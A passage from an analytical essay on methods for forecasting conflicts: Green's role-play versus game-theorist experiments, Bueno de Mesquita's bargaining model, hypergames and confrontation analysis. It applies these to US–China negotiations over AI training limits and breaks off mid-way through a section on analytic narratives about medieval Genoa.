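| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Zenith Investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

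In three of the conflicts, the game theorists' most common forecast was more cautious than what happened. They expected the Dutch government to offer the artists a compromise, the supermarket scheme to get a short trial, and British Steel to buy no new plants.

### Why the game theorists' lead disappeared

On average, the game theorists beat unaided judgement by nine percentage points, but this lead came almost entirely from one conflict, Panalba, where they were right 84% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judgement. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) recalculated the averages without Panalba. Guessing, unaided judgement and the game theorists were then each right 27% or 28% of the time, and role-play 61%.

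There is a good reason to leave out the Panalba case, although excluding a case after seeing the results can be a way of getting the answer one wants. The game theorists did best on Panalba, but it was the least like a game of the six conflicts. Its role-play had only a company board, with nobody to represent the patients or the regulator, whereas the other five involved people with different aims dealing with one another. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who argued that people tend to act in their own interest in anonymous settings but behave quite differently when they deal with each other strategically.

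Paul Goodwin, and separately Erev, Roth and colleagues, offered another explanation for the poor results, that game theorists might forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. In Telco Takeover, the American phone company Alltel tried to buy a smaller rival, CenturyTel, which wanted to sell only its mobile business. Personal Grievance was a dispute between an employee and her manager over her pay grade. In Water Dispute, from 1975, Iraq was threatening to bomb a new Syrian dam on the Euphrates as Syria filled the reservoir behind it. Troops were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia brought the two governments together, and Syria agreed to release more water.

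| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Personal Grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Average of all eight | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts than on the old ones, averaging 39% correct, but unaided students averaged 38% on the same three. Across all eight conflicts, excluding Panalba, 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts and students made 354, and both groups were right 31% of the time. Role-play, which Green now called simulated interaction, produced 105 forecasts and was right 62% of the time. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), an earlier draft, lists 102 forecasts by game theorists and 357 by students, and puts the students at 32%.

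Role-players forecast better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Green reports that 77 academics, students, police educators and others with an interest in conflict typically expected the opposite. They guessed that game theorists would be right 50% of the time, student role-players 40% and students using their own judgement 30%.

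Role-play forecasts were also more useful combined than individually. The groups' most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, all except Artists' Protest, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. Combining forecasts helps only when individual forecasters are more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, and the game theorists seldom were.

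### Experts, analogies and imagined roles

Experts in conflict who used only their own judgement were right about one time in three, no better than the game theorists, so a lack of knowledge about conflict probably doesn't explain the game theorists' results. This fits the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, which *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) cites as showing that knowing many facts about a country doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do.

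Experts did better when they used structured analogies, a method in which a forecaster lists similar past conflicts, rates their similarity, and uses the closest ones to make a forecast. They were right in 45% of 60 forecasts, well above chance but well below role-play. The method depends on finding good precedents. For two superpowers close to AGI, the nearest precedents are probably nuclear weapons and the space race, and people disagree about how similar those are.

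Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested whether putting yourself in the other side's shoes, as negotiators are often told to do, works as a forecasting method. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to think about how each party would see a conflict before predicting the decision. Over nine conflicts, the experts were right in 31% of 101 forecasts and the undergraduates in 33% of 107, compared with the 28% expected from guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time.

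Role-playing seems to improve forecasts through interaction rather than empathy. Someone who imagines both sides of a negotiation has to invent each side's replies, and will probably invent ones that make sense to them. In a role-play, the replies come from another person who wants something different. The experiments don't show that this is why role-playing helps, but they suggest that an analyst can't get the same benefit by thinking hard alone.

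### Did anyone test game theory?

The strongest objection to these experiments is that the game theorists may not have used game theory. Green asked them how they had reached each forecast and had five economics students rate their answers from 0 to 10. The average score for applying game theory was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Green later acknowledged that there was no evidence the participants had built formal models, and suggested a study that required them to.

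Green defined game theory from the start as whatever game theorists do when asked for a practical forecast. By that definition the test is fair, and it is the right test for an official deciding whom to consult. It is evidence against naming a game and predicting its outcome without working out any payoffs, which is close to what many of these experts appear to have done. It doesn't measure how often a carefully built model would be right.

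Of the 95 game theorists who wrote back to decline to take part, 72 said they were too busy, four wanted more information, and six thought that applying game theory to such problems was inappropriate. One of the six wrote that a game of chicken may model a situation well without giving "a prediction of what the outcome will be with real players." Another valued game theory for help in thinking a situation through, but not for computing its outcome.

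There is only weak evidence that the results were due to a poor choice of participants or a lack of effort. In the second study, game theorists with fewer than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more were right 29%. Those who spent more than 40 minutes on a forecast did slightly worse than those who spent less. Green let the game theorists skip conflicts and told them he would publish their names, which gave them a reason to try. Armstrong argues that the design favoured them, since they had chosen to take part and presumably wanted game theory to do well.

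But Armstrong is not a neutral judge. Four of the six original conflicts and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts came from earlier research by him and his colleagues, and he had arranged for the journal to accept Green's paper as long as Green answered any serious criticisms from reviewers. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that none of the critics' concerns threatened the case for role-play. The experiments would be more convincing if sceptics had run some of them, as Armstrong invited them to do.

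The choice of conflicts is a bigger problem, because Green looked for cases with readily available information, and these may not be typical. Armstrong checked whether the first six were unusually hard for unaided judges, which would have made role-play look good. He found that role-play reduced errors by about half in both the easier and harder cases. This makes one kind of bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the eight conflicts are representative. Three were disputes between employers and employees, and only one was between states.

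The lists of options may also have made forecasting too easy. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was written after the conflict had ended, so it was certain to include the actual outcome. A forecaster who starts without a list might never think of that outcome. This affects every method, but perhaps not equally, because a group that is free to negotiate can invent an outcome that isn't on the list, and would then have had to match it to one of the options.

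A related complaint is that counting forecasts as right or wrong ignores near misses. British Steel bought two steel plants, for example, and a forecast of one would have been more useful to someone selling plants than a forecast of none. Green therefore had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, while the game theorists' forecasts averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for options chosen at random.

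Role-plays can warn of an outcome even when they more often end in a different one. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using their own judgement put the chance of the contract being cancelled at 12%, but 42% of role-plays ended that way, as did the real talks. An analyst who reported only the most common role-play result, an agreement, would have missed this warning.

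### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining models

Green's participants mostly read a description and made a judgement. In Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's method, specialists only estimate each party's position, power and salience (how much it cares about the issue), and a computer calculates the forecast.

In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith reproduce an example from European negotiations over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted four years; Belgium, Greece and Ireland wanted seven; and Britain, France and Italy wanted ten. Germany had a power of 0.16 and a salience of 80, while Ireland had a power of 0.05 and a salience of 10.

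Each country's weight is its power multiplied by salience, which gives 12.8 for Germany and 0.5 for Ireland. The four-year group has a combined weight of 24.8, the seven-year group 9.3 and the ten-year group 33.6. In a contest between seven years and ten, the four-year group sides with seven, so seven wins by 34.1 to 33.6. Seven also easily beats four, so the bargaining starts there. The model then estimates whether each country would gain by challenging each of the others, given who would support it. Countries that expect to lose a challenge shift their positions, and the process repeats until the issue is settled.

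The example also shows that small errors in the estimates can have a large effect. Britain's salience is 90. If it were 94, ten years would beat seven by 34.2 to 34.1, and the starting point would move by three years. No specialist can tell a salience of 90 from one of 94. Later rounds of bargaining might reduce or increase the effect of such an error, so anyone using the model should vary the estimates and see whether the forecast changes.

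The best-known claim for the model's accuracy comes from the CIA. In a Hoover Institution article, Stanley Feder, a former senior analyst at the agency, says that the CIA tested the model on scores of issues before the events happened and found it right 90% of the time. This is much better evidence than a list of successes picked afterwards. But we can't compare the 90% with the 31% and 62% above, because those figures come from conflicts in which a guess would have been right 28% of the time, and political issues vary greatly in difficulty. If most of the CIA's issues ended with little change, someone who always predicted little change would also have scored well. The significance of the 90% depends on how much better the model did than the agency's own analysts on the same issues, and on how precise its forecasts had to be to count as right.

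Tetlock objected that claims like this need testing in peer-reviewed journals and against other methods. Bueno de Mesquita agreed but argued that he had already met this standard with hundreds of published forecasts, most of them accepted for publication before anyone knew the outcomes. When he and others compared models on European Union decisions, his model did better than the alternatives in 1994, but some of them did better in a larger test in 2006. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) reports in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that a new version beat its competitors in most tests on European data, though he acknowledges that a newer rival might do better still. The new version was tested partly on the 2006 data, whose outcomes were already public, whereas an official needs forecasts made before the outcome is known.

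One of Bueno de Mesquita's tests for a forecasting method is whether other people can learn it and repeat its success. Scholz and his co-authors, who worked for Australia's defence science agency, found this difficult to do with his method. Bueno de Mesquita had not published the computer code, which belonged to his former firm, but said his papers contained enough of the mathematics for others to build something close to it. The researchers reported "significant errors and obfuscations" in those papers. One formula could require a fractional power of a negative number, which has no real value. The probability that a rival stays put if nobody challenges it was 1 in one paper and 0.5 in two others.

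Scholz and colleagues eventually built a version of Bueno de Mesquita's model that reproduced his published results reasonably well. But they couldn't examine how he gets estimates from specialists, because he hadn't described it in the open literature. If much of the accuracy comes from skilful interviewing, another team could run the same program and forecast much worse. They also didn't cover the new model he announced in 2009, and the success rate of one version is weak evidence of how well the next will do.

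Tetlock and Bueno de Mesquita also disagreed about a competition in the *Financial Times*, which asked readers to choose a number from 0 to 100 as close as possible to two-thirds of the average choice. If others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is about 33. But if everyone works that out, the best answer falls to about 22, and so on down to zero, which is the equilibrium. The readers' choices averaged around 18. Tetlock took this as a failure of game theory. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the readers were playing a different game, because many people would tie at zero and each have only a tiny chance of the prize, so picking a higher number could make sense. He may be right, but a forecaster would have needed to know which game the readers were playing before the competition.

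### Forecasting AI policy between governments

None of these experiments involved AI, and only the Iraqi-Syrian water dispute was between two governments. In that dispute, role-play groups were right in nine of ten forecasts, game theorists in six of eight, and unaided students in 18 of 35. Role-play did best again, but one more correct forecast by a game theorist would have nearly closed the gap between them. The evidence that role-play beats game theorists comes from the eight conflicts together, and it is very thin for disputes between states.

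In these experiments, training in game theory gave no visible advantage in predicting how people would deal with each other, so an economist's forecast that two governments will race deserves no extra trust unless it comes with a model and evidence for the payoffs. Forecasts by experts on China or arms control deserve no extra trust either if they rest on judgement alone. But nobody should expect role-players to be right about AI policy 62% of the time, because that figure depends on how many options there were and how hard the conflicts were.

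An analyst who wants to try role-play should choose one decision with a date, because the experiments tested single decisions and not rivalries that last for years. For example, the analyst could ask what the United States and China will announce about inspecting data centres at their next summit. Asking whether the two countries will race is too broad. It's best to write down the possible answers beforehand, which might be nothing, further talks, an exchange of information, inspections of declared sites, or something else.

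Role-play also makes it easy to drop the assumption that each state is a single player. The British Steel groups had ten roles within one company. An AI version could have a president, a security adviser, a trade official and the head of an AI company on each side. Green estimated that ten role-plays cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of which goes into writing the description. A mistake in the description would mislead every group, so ten groups that reach the same decision are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The accuracy figures here come from human groups, so anyone using AI models to play the parts would also have to check their forecasts against real decisions.

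The description matters even more for AI than for a pay dispute. Students already know roughly what a strike is like, but they have to learn from the description how dangerous a hurried AGI would be and how likely inspectors are to find a secret data centre. Its writer therefore has to make the same assumptions that decide the outcome in a payoff table. Researchers can test the effect of an assumption by writing two versions that differ only in, say, the size of the shared risk, and giving each to several groups. If the groups that read about a high risk mostly accept inspections and the others mostly refuse them, the forecast depends on what the two governments believe about the risk. If both sets of groups refuse, the obstacle is probably something else, which the transcripts of their negotiations may show.

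## When the parties do not see the same game

The designer of a role-play can give both sides the same account of the danger, but governments rely on their own. If one government thinks AGI built in a hurry would be very dangerous and the other doesn't, no single payoff table fits them both, and an analyst who works out the equilibrium of either government's table may still not be able to predict what they will do.

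Some game theorists therefore use games to structure a problem rather than solve it. They list the parties and what each could do, compare what each thinks the others want, and look for threats and promises that nobody would believe. Operational researchers, who study practical decisions for armies, companies and public services, call such tools problem structuring methods. Groups use them to agree on what their problem is before calculating an answer.

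### Metagames

Nigel Howard set out an early tool of this kind in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) thought he had been wrong to hope that game theory would turn towards practical applications, but he named Howard among the notable exceptions.

In a metagame, a player chooses a policy for responding to the other player instead of choosing a move. The running example with c = 10 is a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 70, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 30. State B has four policies: always restrain, always race, copy A, or do the opposite of A. If B copies, A gets 60 by restraining and 50 by racing, so A restrains. But B could then get 70 by switching to "always race", so this isn't yet an equilibrium.

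Howard's solution was to add another level, at which A chooses a response to each of B's policies. Suppose A restrains if B's policy is to copy, and races otherwise. B now gets 60 by copying, 50 by always racing and 30 from either of the other policies. Neither state can gain by changing its plan, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. (Mutual racing is one too.)

One objection to Howard's metagame is that a state in a single round can't see its rival's policy before it acts. Howard doesn't assume that it can, just as a chess player can plan without knowing the opponent's future moves. But a chess player sees each move before replying to it, whereas these states never see each other's policies. The metagame is therefore better understood as a list of the expectations that would support restraint than as a proof that rational states will show restraint.

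The analysis of options is a simpler tool that came out of it. In *Confrontation Analysis*, Bennett (2004) explains that the analyst lists yes-or-no options for each party and picks a scenario, which is one combination of these options. If a party could improve its position by moving away from that scenario, the analyst asks whether the others could respond in a way that would make that party regret the move. Starting from mutual restraint, A could improve from 60 to 70 by racing, but B could race too and leave A with 50, so mutual restraint counts as stable.

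This needs no discount factor or detection probability, so a group can do it on a whiteboard in an afternoon. But it leaves open whether B would notice in time, and earlier sections showed that this can determine the outcome.

### Hypergames

Peter Bennett, a British operational researcher, introduced hypergames in 1977. In a hypergame each player has its own version of the game, and the versions may differ in who the players are, what they can do or what they want. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors exists, and compares the example to a well-known hypergame study of the fall of France in 1940.

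In an AI rivalry, the states might agree on everything except the size of the shared risk. Suppose A puts it at 30 and B puts it at 10:

| | Shared risk (c) | T | R | P | S | Game it sees | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Stag hunt | both restrain |
| State B | 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | both race |

Each state assumes that the other sees the same game. A thinks both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so it holds back. B thinks racing is best whatever A does, so it races. A expected a payoff of 60 and gets 10 by its own reckoning, while B expected 50 and gets 70. Bennett called a result like this a strategic surprise.

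The states may also draw the wrong lessons from it. A knows that it would never race against a partner it trusted, so it may conclude that B is hostile or was too frightened to cooperate. A's restraint looks irrational to B, which may suspect that A couldn't keep up or has a secret programme. In fact, the states acted differently only because they disagree about how dangerous AGI is.

The analyst can now ask which correction would change the result. The payoffs below use each state's own estimate of the risk.

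| Correction | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | restrains | races | 10, 70 |
| A learns that B puts the risk at 10 | races | races | 30, 50 |
| B learns that A puts the risk at 30 but keeps its own estimate | restrains | races | 10, 70 |
| A lowers its own estimate to 10 | races | races | 50, 50 |
| B raises its own estimate to 30 and expects A to restrain | restrains | restrains | 60, 60 |

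Only a change in B's view of the danger produces mutual restraint. Any estimate above 20 is enough if B is certain that A will hold back. Better knowledge of each other doesn't help, and when A learns what B really thinks, A starts racing too. B does better while A is mistaken, so B has a reason to tell A that it shares A's fears.

Suppose instead that both states put the risk at 30 but each believes the other puts it at 10. Both race, though both would prefer mutual restraint and neither would exploit the other. Here, learning and believing each other's true estimates would be enough to prevent the race. But they may never find out, because each sees the other do exactly what it expected. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) describes as a key result that an outcome can be stable under misperception, since players whose expectations come true have no reason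 to revise them.

An earlier section used probabilities to represent doubts about a rival. That works if A has considered that B might see a prisoner's dilemma and can estimate how likely that is. A hypergame also covers the case in which A has never considered the possibility. Once A realises that B may see a different game, theorists call the situation a second-level hypergame. If B also has a view of what A believes about B, they call it a third-level hypergame. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level because experiments suggest that people seldom reason any further.

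Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, used the approach to build several simple models of the nuclear rivalry of their day, based on different perceptions that might explain each side's behaviour. Writers on AI have made similar claims without formal models. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, argues that the two countries have different goals. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the Trump administration treats AI as a race that America can and should win. China's plan also calls AI a focus of international competition, but it stresses economic development, and China has been quicker to pass laws on AI.

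These are public documents, and they don't show how dangerous either government thinks a hurried AGI would be. Differences in wording can also mislead. When the two countries set up their dialogue in September 2026, the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the different names are not evidence that the two governments see different games.

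The dialogue could still correct either kind of mistake. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, proposes talks on terminology and risk frameworks, along with parallel exercises in which each side works through AI accidents. Governments would mainly learn about each other from talks on terminology, and that is enough only if both already fear the race. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both ran the same tests and got alarming results, they might raise their estimates of the danger itself.

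### Positions, threats and dilemmas

A hypergame represents two parties' misunderstanding of each other, but not how they might get out of a deadlock. In the 1990s Howard, Bennett and Jim Bryant developed drama theory, which treats a conflict as a series of episodes in which the parties' preferences and options can change. Confrontation analysis applies drama theory to the moment when everyone has made their demands.

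The analyst again lists yes-or-no options. Each party has a position, which is the outcome it publicly asks the others to accept, and a fallback, which is what it says it will do if they refuse. If everybody carries out their fallback, the result is the threatened future. Bennett describes six dilemmas that can then affect a party, here called A, in its dealings with B:

| Dilemma | A has it if | What it makes difficult |
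|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | A could gain by breaking its own proposal | getting others to believe A's promise |
| Trust | B could gain by breaking A's proposal | relying on B's promise |
| Deterrence | A's fallback leaves B with something B prefers to A's proposal | putting pressure on B |
| Rejection | B's proposal is no worse for A than the threatened future | refusing B's proposal |
| Threat | A could gain by not carrying out its own threat | getting others to believe the threat |
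| Positioning | A likes B's proposal at least as much as its own | arguing for A's own proposal |

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two states that both propose mutual restraint face cooperation and trust dilemmas. In the standard game of chicken, two states that each demand that the other give way both face a rejection dilemma, because giving way is better for each of them than a crash.

According to drama theory, these dilemmas put pressure on each party to change its position or try to make its promise or threat believable. Emotion helps with both. Anger suggests that a government might really carry out a threat even if doing so would hurt it, and warmth suggests that it will keep a promise. People then find reasons for what they feel, and their preferences may really change. They may also be faking, so the analyst still has to check what each side would gain by lying.

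### An options table for a limit on frontier training

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a limit on their largest AI training runs. The US wants inspections and wants to keep its controls on chip exports to China. China wants the limit without inspections and wants the chip controls lifted. These positions are invented, though each draws on things people have proposed.

| Option | US position | Chinese position | Threatened future |
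|---|---|---|---|
| US limits its largest training runs | yes | yes | no |
| US keeps its chip controls | yes | no | yes |
| US admits inspectors | yes | no | no |
| China limits its largest training runs | yes | yes | no |
| China admits inspectors | yes | no | no |

As the row for chip controls shows, the controls stay whether China accepts or rejects the American position, so they give Beijing no reason to accept. If China agreed, it would give up large training runs and let foreigners into its data centres, and it would get only American restraint in return. If Beijing thinks the shared risk is low, it may prefer the future the US threatens to the one the US offers, which would leave the US with a deterrence dilemma.

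Chinese officials may not think the threatened future is too bad. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. The gap might have narrowed even faster without the controls, but a Chinese official who expects to catch up anyway has little to fear from a refusal.

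The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for wanting to deny China advanced chips while supporting international governance that would need China's cooperation, and says a more incoherent stance is hard to imagine. The options table suggests a narrower criticism. A government can consistently want both chip controls and international governance, but it can't use the controls as a bargaining tool if it intends to keep them regardless.

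To resolve this, Washington could improve its proposal by offering to relax some controls once inspectors confirm that China is keeping to the limit, or it could make refusal worse for China by threatening tighter controls. Bennett notes that a party can logically do both, but that it's hard to insist a deal is possible while vilifying the other side to justify the threats.

Relaxing the chip controls helps only if Beijing wants them relaxed. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), language models played 13 parties to the dispute over the 2022 controls, each with objectives and red lines taken from that party's record. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they justified its drive for self-reliance. This is weak evidence about the real government, but an analyst who has assumed that China wants the controls lifted should check that assumption first.

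China's position has a different weakness. If China and the US both promise to limit training and neither admits inspectors, China might gain by training a large model in secret. China therefore has a cooperation dilemma, because the US has no reason to believe its promise. The US might also gain by cheating, which gives China a trust dilemma.

As with the secret breakouts discussed earlier, cheating brings less advantage the sooner the other side notices. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first side to cheat builds a lead if detection is slow, but has only about an even chance of winning the race if detection is rapid.

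So China could escape its cooperation dilemma by accepting inspections that are fast enough, but that would make the deal less attractive to a government with secrets to protect. The dilemma would also disappear if China came to put the shared risk at 30, like state A in the hypergame, because it would then lose by cheating. It would still have to convince its rival that it had changed its mind.

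### Sarajevo and Iraq

The best-documented use of confrontation analysis is Howard's work on peacekeeping in Bosnia, which Britain's defence research agency commissioned in 1997. CCRP, a Pentagon research programme, published it as a book, *Confrontation Analysis* (1999).

Howard analysed the crisis that followed the bombing of a Sarajevo market square in February 1994. The commander of the UN force had to stop the Bosnian Serbs from shelling the city. He wanted both sides to cease fire and the Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons, but the Bosnian government refused even to attend talks, because it hoped the massacre would bring foreign armies in on its side. The commander then threatened to blame the government publicly. His anger made the threat believable, and the government gave way.

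NATO then threatened the Serbs with air strikes. In Howard's analysis, this posed no dilemma for the Serbs, since Russia seemed ready to back them and they expected to gain from a confrontation between Russia and the West. The United States and Britain did face dilemmas, because they feared such a confrontation. The Serbs came under pressure only when Russia changed its position, offering to send troops to supervise the withdrawal and implying that the Serbs would lose its support if they refused. They accepted, and crowds cheered the Russian soldiers when they arrived.

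The analysis also shows that parties at different levels can leave out different players. The Western governments were arguing with Russia and the Serbs about air strikes and assumed the Bosnian government would go along, but the UN commander knew it wouldn't. Someone who models the AI race as a game between Washington and Beijing could make a similar mistake by assuming an AI company will go along.

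But this is evidence that the method can describe a crisis, not that it helps anyone handle one. Howard worked years later from published accounts, and admits that his explanations came after the fact. He asks whether the analysis would have helped the commander, and answers by imagining how the crisis would have gone with it. His preface reports later research that found NATO commanders in Bosnia were already winning confrontations daily by using common sense. Howard still expected his method to bring striking improvements, but the research didn't compare officers who used it with officers who didn't.

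The CCRP book also recommends that officers role-play the confrontation after analysing it. Kesten Green's experiments suggest that role-play improves forecasts by itself, so if officers did better after the whole exercise, it would be hard to know how much the options table had contributed.

Bennett tried something closer to a real test. Over a few days in late January 2003, while the United States and Britain were still seeking UN support for an attack on Iraq, he analysed the crisis using only news reports and published the result unchanged. He noticed that the two governments' statements left it unclear whether they wanted to disarm Saddam Hussein or overthrow him. Saddam had no reason to disarm if they meant to overthrow him anyway.

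A year later, Bennett thought his analysis had held up well, though he should have given more weight to the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons. But he was judging his own work on a single case, and he had made no firm forecast about whether there would be a war or a UN resolution. For comparison, he cites the political scientist Philip Schrodt, who quickly wrote down some predictions in 1985 after American aircraft forced down a plane carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Most came true. Schrodt considered the predictions ordinary and knew of no formal model that could do nearly as well.

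### Can anyone prove the analyst wrong?

The analysis depends heavily on who builds the table. Bennett acknowledges that people can usually follow a finished model but find it hard to fit a real case into one, because they don't know which parties and options to include. If they include everything, the table soon becomes unmanageable. Five yes-or-no options give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Confrontation analysis reduces the work by looking mainly at the positions and the threatened future, but someone still has to decide what these are.

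Bennett's own list of reasons for Saddam's partial compliance shows the risk. Bennett suggested that Saddam might have expected an attack whatever he did, thought partial compliance would satisfy Washington, hoped to divide his opponents, or planned to comply at the last moment. The list doesn't include Coe and Vaynman's explanation for Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s, which is that inspections exposed Saddam to his enemies.

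Drama theory is also more open than ordinary game theory to the complaint that a modeller can change the payoffs to fit any outcome, because it assumes that preferences change. An analyst can say that anger made a party carry out its threat, or that a dilemma made it back down. Bennett raises the same worry about theories that "explain" any sequence of events in ways nobody can test.

He replies that the analyst should predict behaviour rather than outcomes, and use the model for diagnosis. Even if we knew that two parties were playing chicken, we couldn't say who would give way, but we would expect them to make commitments they can't undo and to claim that they would rather crash than lose. An analyst can also infer several possible explanations from what the parties are doing, and then say which future events would favour each one.

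That answers the objection only if the analyst writes those events down beforehand. In the example of the training limit, suppose one analyst thinks the talks have stalled because Beijing finds the threatened future tolerable, and another thinks Washington doesn't believe Beijing's promise. If the first is right, we would expect American negotiators to spend their time offering to relax chip controls or threatening to tighten them. If the second is right, we would expect both sides to argue mostly about inspections. Records of the next round of talks could favour one diagnosis over the other, even if the talks fail.

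Nobody seems to have published a full confrontation analysis of AI policy. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 hypergame studies that could be adapted for software agents, in fields such as cybersecurity, robotics and communications, but they don't list AI governance among those fields. They found that people who applied the theory often simplified it. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) builds on a descendant of metagame analysis. In one of its examples, two nations can escalate or de-escalate, and intelligence both supports and contradicts the claim that one of them is able to escalate. The example isn't about AI, but an analyst could use the same approach for conflicting reports of a hidden data centre.

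*GPS-Bench* comes closest, because its 13 parties could propose joint actions and so change the game they were in. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members, and pooled their money in two rival programmes for building chips and AI. The parties were language models working from descriptions written for them, so the result has the same weakness as an options table. A research team could measure that weakness before a summit by giving several analysts the same documents, having each build a table alone, and counting how often they find the same dilemmas.

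## Joining a game to a historical case: analytic narratives

An analytic narrative explains a historical case by combining a detailed account of events with a formal model, usually a game. The name comes from a 1998 book, *Analytic Narratives*, in which Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast each explained one case, from civil war in medieval Genoa to a twentieth-century agreement on coffee exports. Before a summit, an analyst can only guess what each side wants and what it would do if the talks failed, but a past conflict has a known outcome and there may be letters, minutes and account books to check such guesses against.

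### From a puzzle to a game

The five never settled whether they had a method or only an approach, as Bates, Greif and colleagues (2000), in *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, admit. Levi and Weingast (2022), in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, later described the procedure more fully. Together, the two accounts suggest six steps:

1. Choose a puzzle, meaning an outcome that historians have described but not explained, and that depended on how the parties expected each other to act.
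2. Use the record to establish who the main actors were, what they wanted, what they could do and which rules constrained them.
3. Build a game from those facts.
4. Work out what else should be true if the game is right. This includes comparative statics, or how the outcome should change with circumstances, and what the actors must have expected to happen if they had chosen differently.
5. Compare these implications with the case and with rival explanations.
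6. Revise the game or give it up.

Bates had to revise his model of the coffee agreement. From 1962 to 1989 the International Coffee Organization limited its members' exports to keep prices up. Bates began with a model of oligopoly, in which a few large sellers restrict supply. But Brazil and Colombia, the main producers, had tried to recruit other producers in the 1950s and failed. They succeeded only when the United States supported them, even though it buys coffee and should want it cheap. In *Analytic Narratives*, a 2019 handbook chapter that shares the book's title, Mongin summarises Bates's explanation that the producers warned the State Department about communism and that some large American coffee companies supported their lobbying. A model of sellers alone could not explain this support, so Bates moved to one that included politics.

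The hardest thing to establish is what the actors expected to happen if they chose differently, because they never did. Levi and Weingast illustrate the difficulty with a country that keeps a large, expensive army and a rival that doesn't attack. Perhaps the army deters the rival, or perhaps the rival never wanted to attack and the army is a waste of money. Both fit the events equally well, so the analyst has to find evidence of what the rival believed.

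The same problem arises in the running example. Suppose B inspects A's data centres for ten years and A never races. If A puts the shared risk at 10, it would have raced without the inspections. If A puts the risk at 30 and trusts B, it would have held back anyway. The record of inspections and restraint is identical in both cases, but the inspections kept A from racing only in the first.

Bates and colleagues also advise against using a ready-made game such as the prisoner's dilemma. The same game can end with the problem solved or unsolved depending on the context, as repeated play showed, so naming the game explains very little. They recommend building a game around the rules and institutions of the particular case.

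### Why Genoa's clans stopped fighting

Greif wanted to explain the timing of war and peace in Genoa, a city-state that lived by Mediterranean trade. Elected consuls governed it from 1096, and powerful clans competed for control of the office. The clans lived in peace until 1164 and then fought a civil war until 1194, although the system of government hadn't changed and the balance between the clans apparently hadn't either. In 1194 Genoa replaced the consuls with a podestà, a magistrate from outside the city, and peace lasted until 1334. Trade flourished in both peaceful periods, especially towards the end of the first.

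Greif attributes the change in 1164 to a change in the threat from the German Emperor. The clan that controlled the consulate got a larger share of the profits from trade, but it also had to defend the city. In an example with invented numbers, control is worth 40 to a clan and the clan loses 10 by fighting for it, so it attacks when its chance of winning is above 25%. If the ruling clan also has to spend 20 on defence against the Emperor, control is worth only 20, and a clan attacks only when its chance is above 50%. Each clan can then deter the other with fewer soldiers and invest more in joint trade. But if the Emperor's threat disappears, a clan with a 40% chance of winning now has a reason to attack.

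For the later peace, Greif uses a game with three players. Clan 1 decides whether to challenge clan 2, which then decides whether to fight, and the podestà decides whose side to take. The payoffs below are again only an illustration:

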